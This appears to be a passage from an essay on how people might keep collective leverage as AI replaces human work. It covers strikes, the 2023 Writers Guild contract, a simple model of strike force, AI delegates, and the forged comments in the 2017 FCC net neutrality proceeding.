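Winning limits on AI in individual countries might not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence. If campaigns in three leading countries each had an independent 30 percent chance of winning strong limits, the chance of all three succeeding would be less than 3 percent. The odds would be better if one country's limits encouraged the others to follow.

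Governments have one advantage over citizens, which is that only a few countries lead in advanced AI. Those countries are closer to Olson's intermediate group, in which each member notices what the others do. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the European Union, China and the United States because their institutions differ so much. Some countries might then preserve more human influence and give others an example to copy, unless competition forced them to give up that influence first.

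### Acting before leverage disappears

Even a well-organized public needs a way to make companies and governments give in. Strikes work because employers lose money when people stop working. Refusing to pay taxes can work because governments need the revenue. In the US, taxes on individuals' incomes and wages supply about four-fifths of federal revenue. Kulveit and colleagues argue that both kinds of pressure weaken as AI takes over more work. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders to attack a crowd, but that check would disappear if autonomous weapons replaced them.

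Hollywood's writers used this kind of leverage in 2023, while studios still needed them. About 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days over pay and AI. Under the contract that ended the strike, studios may not require writers to use AI, and they may not use AI-generated material to undermine a writer's credit. Studios must also tell writers when material they give them was generated by AI. The contract left open whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts.

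The writers each had a career at stake, and they had a union, a contract to negotiate and colleagues who would notice if they broke the strike. Most people who might lose influence to AI have no such organization. The contract expired in May 2026, so the guild had to bargain for its protections again. If studios came to need far fewer writers, another strike would worry them less.

Employees of AI companies may have even more leverage for now. They are a fairly small group, many of them know one another, and their skills are hard to replace. In July 2026, some of them signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Signing a letter is much less risky than refusing to work, so we can't infer from the letter alone how many would strike. Their leverage would shrink if AI took over the research they do.

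People may be most willing to resist when they have little leverage left. In a simple model, the force of a strike is the share of work that people still do multiplied by the share of people who want to strike, which is assumed to equal the share of work that AI has taken. The force is 0.09 when AI does a tenth of the work, 0.25 when it does half, and 0.09 again when it does nine-tenths, so a movement that waited until nearly everyone wanted to strike would be no stronger than one that began when few people did.

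Workers' leverage might not decline smoothly. If AI did most of a company's work but only people could install and repair its machines, a strike by those people could still shut the company down. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before it is complete. If bargaining power followed the same path, workers would have little warning before they lost it.

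Votes do not depend on work in the same way. Retired Americans have no labour to withhold, yet politicians are careful not to offend them. This is a serious problem for the claim that influence depends on economic usefulness. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that retired people live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that their governments still rely on human officials and soldiers. No electorate has ever lacked those protections, so nobody can yet test the reply. If it is right, people should use their votes early to secure rights that later governments would find hard to remove, much as Californians did when they put tax limits into their constitution with Proposition 13.

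### Cheaper organizing and forged support

AI could also make collective action easier. It can translate an appeal, answer supporters' questions and keep track of hundreds of bills, work that would otherwise require paid staff. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that advocate for people's interests, along with better tools for cooperation and bargaining. In the earlier example, helping the campaign was worth a tenth of a cent to a self-interested person. If her AI system could read a bill and write to Congress for less than that, she would have reason to take part.

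But a legislator learns little about how much the sender cares from a letter that takes no effort. Members of Congress paid attention to the calls against SOPA partly because each caller had gone to some trouble and might also vote. If everyone's software wrote about every bill, offices would probably learn to ignore the letters. Opponents could use the same software.

Someone who uses an AI system to take part in politics might not have decided anything herself. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person who values a forest but is short of time, so she asks an AI system to write a public comment about a development there. If the comment does not reflect what she thinks, she has taken part in the decision without expressing her own view. Widespread use of AI delegates could therefore increase political activity while reducing people's influence over it, unless the delegates represented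 them accurately.

Forging support is easier than organizing it, because nobody has to be persuaded. When the Federal Communications Commission proposed repealing the net neutrality rules in 2017, it received about 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies spent $4.2 million to produce more than 8.5 million comments for repeal, or about 50 cents each. The investigation did not find that the companies knew of the fraud. One college student submitted 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names.

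The forgeries probably did not decide the result, since the commission's majority already wanted to repeal the rules. But they made it much harder to learn what the public thought from the comments. Many of the forged comments in 2017 repeated the same wording, which helped investigators find them. Current AI systems can write a different comment for every invented person, and each comment costs far less than 50 cents.

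Forgery can discourage real supporters as well as mislead officials. Conditional cooperators and people in an assurance game look for signs that others are taking part. If they suspect most names on a petition are fake, a high signature count will no longer reassure them. Campaigns could check identities, but that takes effort and may expose people who have reason to fear their employer or government.

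Voting, attending meetings and striking are much harder to fake than letters or online comments. Election officials check who is entitled to vote, and a council member can see how many residents have come to a meeting. Unions know who their members are and can count who has stopped work. As AI makes letters and online comments less convincing, these acts may become more valuable to campaigners. Most of them also require more of people than a click does, so AI could make organizing easier without making it easier to take part in the ways that still impress those in power.
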